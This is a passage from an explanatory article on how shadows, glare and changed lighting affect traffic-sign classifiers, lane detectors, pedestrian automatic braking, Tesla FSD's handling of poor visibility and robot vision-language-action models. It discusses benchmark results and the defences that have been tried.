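| Shadow | 90.3% | 87.9% | 82.5% | 76.4% |
| Rain | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Loss of colour | 88.4% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 69.5% |
| Snow | 88.0% | 83.2% | 72.0% | 52.8% |
| Haze | 89.0% | 78.8% | 54.8% | 51.2% |

The error rate under shadow rose from about 10% at level 2 to 24% at level 5. This is a substantial loss for a classifier that had already seen mild shadows in training, but far less than the near-total failure that chosen shadows caused. The two results can't be compared exactly because the collections, classifiers and shadow strengths differ, but they fit the earlier finding that networks can do fairly well under most lights and fail under the worst one.

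The CURE shadows are ordinary only in that nobody selected them to cause mistakes. According to *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), the dataset's creators added the conditions to original video at set levels. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) describes the shadow condition as dark shades covering part of the sign. Real shadows also change colour slightly, have soft borders, and may fall on dirty or bent signs. The levels aren't matched across conditions, so the table doesn't prove that haze is worse than shadow on a real road.

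Robey also tested a training method that learns from unlabelled pictures how a condition changes an image, then applies such changes to the labelled training pictures. The simplest version, which applies random changes, raised accuracy at shadow level 5 from 76.4% with ordinary training to 81.0%, but lowered it at level 2 from 90.3% to 89.1%. A version that searches for difficult changes scored 76.0% at level 5, slightly below ordinary training.

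Such a method can apply what it learns about light to other signs. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, a network learned from GTSRB how brightness changes a picture. Using that network to train a classifier for CURE-TSR raised accuracy on darkened signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. But in Robey's thesis, the same version of the method barely changed accuracy on overexposed signs (66.0% before and 65.9% after). Overexposure may have destroyed detail that training could not restore.

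### Lane lines in shade

Shadow edges are a particular problem for detecting lane markings. If asphalt reflects 10% of the light and white paint 50%, then in full sun of 100 units, the camera receives 10 from the asphalt and 50 from the paint. In a shadow that lets through a quarter of the light, it receives 2.5 and 12.5. The shaded paint is hardly brighter than the sunlit asphalt, so a detector that looks for bright pixels will lose the line where it enters the shade.

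Comparing each point with its neighbours solves that problem, because the paint is five times as bright as the asphalt in both sun and shade. But this method can mistake the shadow's border for paint, because sunlit asphalt is four times as bright as shaded asphalt, which is nearly as strong a contrast. A crash barrier can cast a long, straight shadow parallel to the road, with an edge where a lane boundary might be. A detector can look for the two edges of a painted stripe, a fixed distance apart, but the shadow of a lamp post or a cable also has two edges, and a gap of sunlight between two shadows looks like a bright stripe.

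CULane, a widely used lane detection benchmark, has separate scores for shadowed and normal images. The two groups show different stretches of road, so a lower score in shadow could also come from worn paint, trees that hide the markings or heavier traffic. Separating these causes would require images of the same road with and without the shadow.

### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

The studies of signs tested classifiers in isolation. Tests on a closed track show how a complete car behaves, but not which part causes that behavior. Clothes that make people stand out to human drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

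*Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*, in Autobody News, describes a test of three 2023 models, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. The cars approached a pedestrian dummy at 25 mph with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crossing, or with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket.

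Two of the cars hit the dummy most of the time, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. The Forester stopped completely in every trial but one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux. CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems* reports that the car still slowed by more than 80% in that trial. The Forester's results show that the task was possible despite darkness and reflective clothing, but three cars with different sensors and software are too few to show why it did better.

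Reflective strips may be difficult because they don't follow the equation for matte surfaces. A matte jacket scatters headlight beams in all directions, while a reflective strip sends most of the light back towards the headlights and the nearby camera. At night, the wearer may appear as a few very bright bars with almost nothing visible between them. A network trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not recognize the bars as part of a person. This would explain the results, but a track test cannot confirm it.

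Automatic braking for pedestrians at night has improved. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that more than half of the first 23 vehicles in the night test IIHS introduced that year earned only a basic score or no credit. The American motoring organisation AAA runs closed-course tests in which a robotic adult pedestrian crosses in front of a car travelling at 25 mph. The cars avoided 0% of impacts at night in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025). They still had difficulty when the pedestrian wore the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers use.

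### Glare, and failing to notice it

Too much light can be as harmful as too little. When the sun shines into a lens, part of the picture reaches the sensor's maximum and the rest loses contrast. A safe system then has to detect that the image is too poor to rely on, and slow down or warn the driver.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating this ability in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that a person must supervise. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

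In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA (2026), the alleged defect is that the system does not detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance or warn the driver appropriately. According to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026), the regulator must complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall.

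The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when the regulator asked Tesla for more information in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), and the documents released by then do not establish a defect. The nine crashes can't be turned into a rate without knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility with the system switched on. The count may also be too low, since Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the regulator suspects Tesla of under-reporting related crashes. The case is only partly about lighting, because fog and dust scatter light and hide objects even when the illumination is good.

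Drivers also report the opposite failure, in which a car brakes for no visible reason, and some blame a shadow on the road. Such an error is possible in principle, since MonoDepth treated a flat black triangle on the road as an obstacle. But a car that brakes as it reaches a bridge's shadow may be reacting to something else, such as a misleading radar echo from the bridge or a wrong speed limit in the map.

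A driver's report is a good reason to investigate, but an investigator would need the car's recordings to establish the cause. If the software detected an obstacle at the shadow's position, but no longer did when the investigator replayed the recording with the shadow edited out, the shadow very probably caused the problem.

### Robot arms in changed light

Robots that handle objects usually work indoors, where someone may switch on a lamp or open a blind. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how such lighting changes affect ten vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tests were simulations based on LIBERO, a standard set of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

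Fei and colleagues changed the lighting by varying its colour, direction and highlight strength, and by switching cast shadows on or off. In a separate test, they moved or turned the main camera, which looks at the scene from outside. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed under normal conditions and how many percentage points it lost.

| Model | Normal conditions | Loss from light | Loss from camera position |
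|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task sets | 97.6% | 6.0 | 39.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 9.6 | 39.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 11.3 | 37.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 12.5 | 19.1 |
| π0 | 94.2% | 14.6 | 78.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 27.1 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 36.1 | 90.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 49.7 | 78.8 |
| Nora | 87.9% | 56.9 | 83.9 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 72.1 | 75.4 |

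Moving the camera lowered every model's score more than changing the light did, with average losses of 62 and 30 points. This matches the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a change of pose reduced classifiers' accuracy far more than coloured light did. Fei and colleagues call the models relatively resilient to lighting, which describes the top half of the table well, but OpenVLA completed only 4.4% of the tasks under changed light. The scores combine all four kinds of lighting change, so they don't show how much the shadows contributed.

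Fei and colleagues attribute the better results to a second camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which lost the most, use only the outside camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view for three models with a wrist camera, the models still completed 43% to 67% of the tasks. Blacking out both views reduced success almost to zero. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera lost 27.1 points, while the two versions with one lost 6.0 and 11.3.

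The wrist camera clearly helps, but it is less certain that this is because light doesn't affect its view. A red lamp turns a bowl red in the wrist camera's picture too. The close view may instead help because the bowl fills much of the picture as the hand approaches, so the robot can correct its movement from the bowl's outline even if the colours are wrong.

More varied training also helped. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional demonstrations with changed lights, cameras, backgrounds and other conditions. On their final benchmark, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras and from 92.7% to 94.9% under changed light. The same software produced the new training conditions and the tests, and their camera angles differed by only 5 degrees, so these gains probably overstate how much the robot would improve in an unfamiliar kitchen.

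*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a system that completes 87.8% of the benchmark's tasks across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points more than the best earlier model it was compared with. The system still has trouble when the camera moves.

All these tests change one condition at a time. When Fei and colleagues changed two at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate losses would predict. In a real room, evening light also brings camera noise and motion blur, so the loss from light alone may underestimate the effect of nightfall. The tests also simulate the light, and they leave out the glare and flicker that affect real cameras.

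### What other sensors, frames and maps can correct

A vehicle or robot can use lidar and radar as well as a camera. Lidar measures distance, so a flat road still measures as flat where a shadow falls on it. Those measurements could correct a camera system that mistook the shadow for an obstacle, and they could reveal the fridge that MonoDepth missed. Radar also works when glare from the sun washes out the camera image, though it gives much less detail. Neither helps much with reading the number on a speed limit sign.

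*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* quotes the regulator as saying that Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras, and adds that the system used to have radar as well. But adding sensors helps only if the system can identify which one is reliable, and the three earlier camera-and-lidar systems in the night tests of *UP-Fuse* could not.

Combining several consecutive frames can correct errors that come and go. If a classifier misreads a sign in 10% of frames and the errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The calculation fails when the same cause is present in every frame. In the outdoor film by Zhong and colleagues, the shadow stayed on the sign and the classifier read the same wrong speed limit in nearly 96% of the frames, so a majority vote would have produced that wrong limit too.

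Movement between frames is more useful for telling shadows from obstacles on the road. As a car approaches a box, the top of the box shifts against the road behind it because the box is closer to the camera. A shadow lies flat on the road, so it moves with the road surface in the image. The difference is small at long range, where a fast car most needs to distinguish the two.

Maps and old photographs can help a network read shadowed signs, because signs seldom change from year to year. Etim added chosen shadows to Google Street View pictures of five American signs, and LISA-CNN misread all five. It classified the stop sign as a pedestrian crossing sign with 85% confidence. Etim then had the network classify three older pictures of each sign and took a majority vote over the old and new readings, which gave the right answer for all five signs.

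Etim calls the defence 100% effective, but the design made that result almost automatic. The network read every older picture correctly, so those readings would always outvote the new one. The same vote would also overrule a correct new reading if the authorities had lowered the speed limit since the older pictures were taken. It might be safer to treat a disagreement as a warning, so that the car keeps to the lower of the two limits or prompts the driver to check.

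### From error rates to accidents

A classifier that misreads 24% of heavily shadowed signs would cause accidents at fewer than 24% of them, because other things also have to go wrong. The car has to keep misreading the sign as it approaches, the map and other sensors have to miss the mistake, and the planning software has to act on it. The driver also has to fail to step in, and someone has to be in the way. The harm depends on the type of error too, since missing a single pedestrian can be fatal but misreading a parking sign may have no effect.

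Very low error rates can also be misleading, because a car processes so many frames. A detector that reports a false obstacle in one frame out of 1,000 seems accurate, but at 30 frames per second it raises nearly two false alarms a minute. A car that braked each time would be undrivable, so its software has to wait for further evidence before it acts. Waiting longer reduces false braking but also delays real braking, and readers can't tell from the error rate for single frames how a manufacturer has balanced the two.

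Even tests of whole cars don't directly predict accident rates. Claims Journal (2025) reports that IIHS research on real crashes found automatic braking reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. The 2025 cars in the AAA tests, however, avoided 60% of impacts at night. The crash records probably include many older cars, and real drivers often go faster than 25 mph and meet pedestrians who don't cross at a steady pace in full view. If the newer systems work as well on the road as on the track, the benefit should begin to appear in night-time crash records as they replace older ones.
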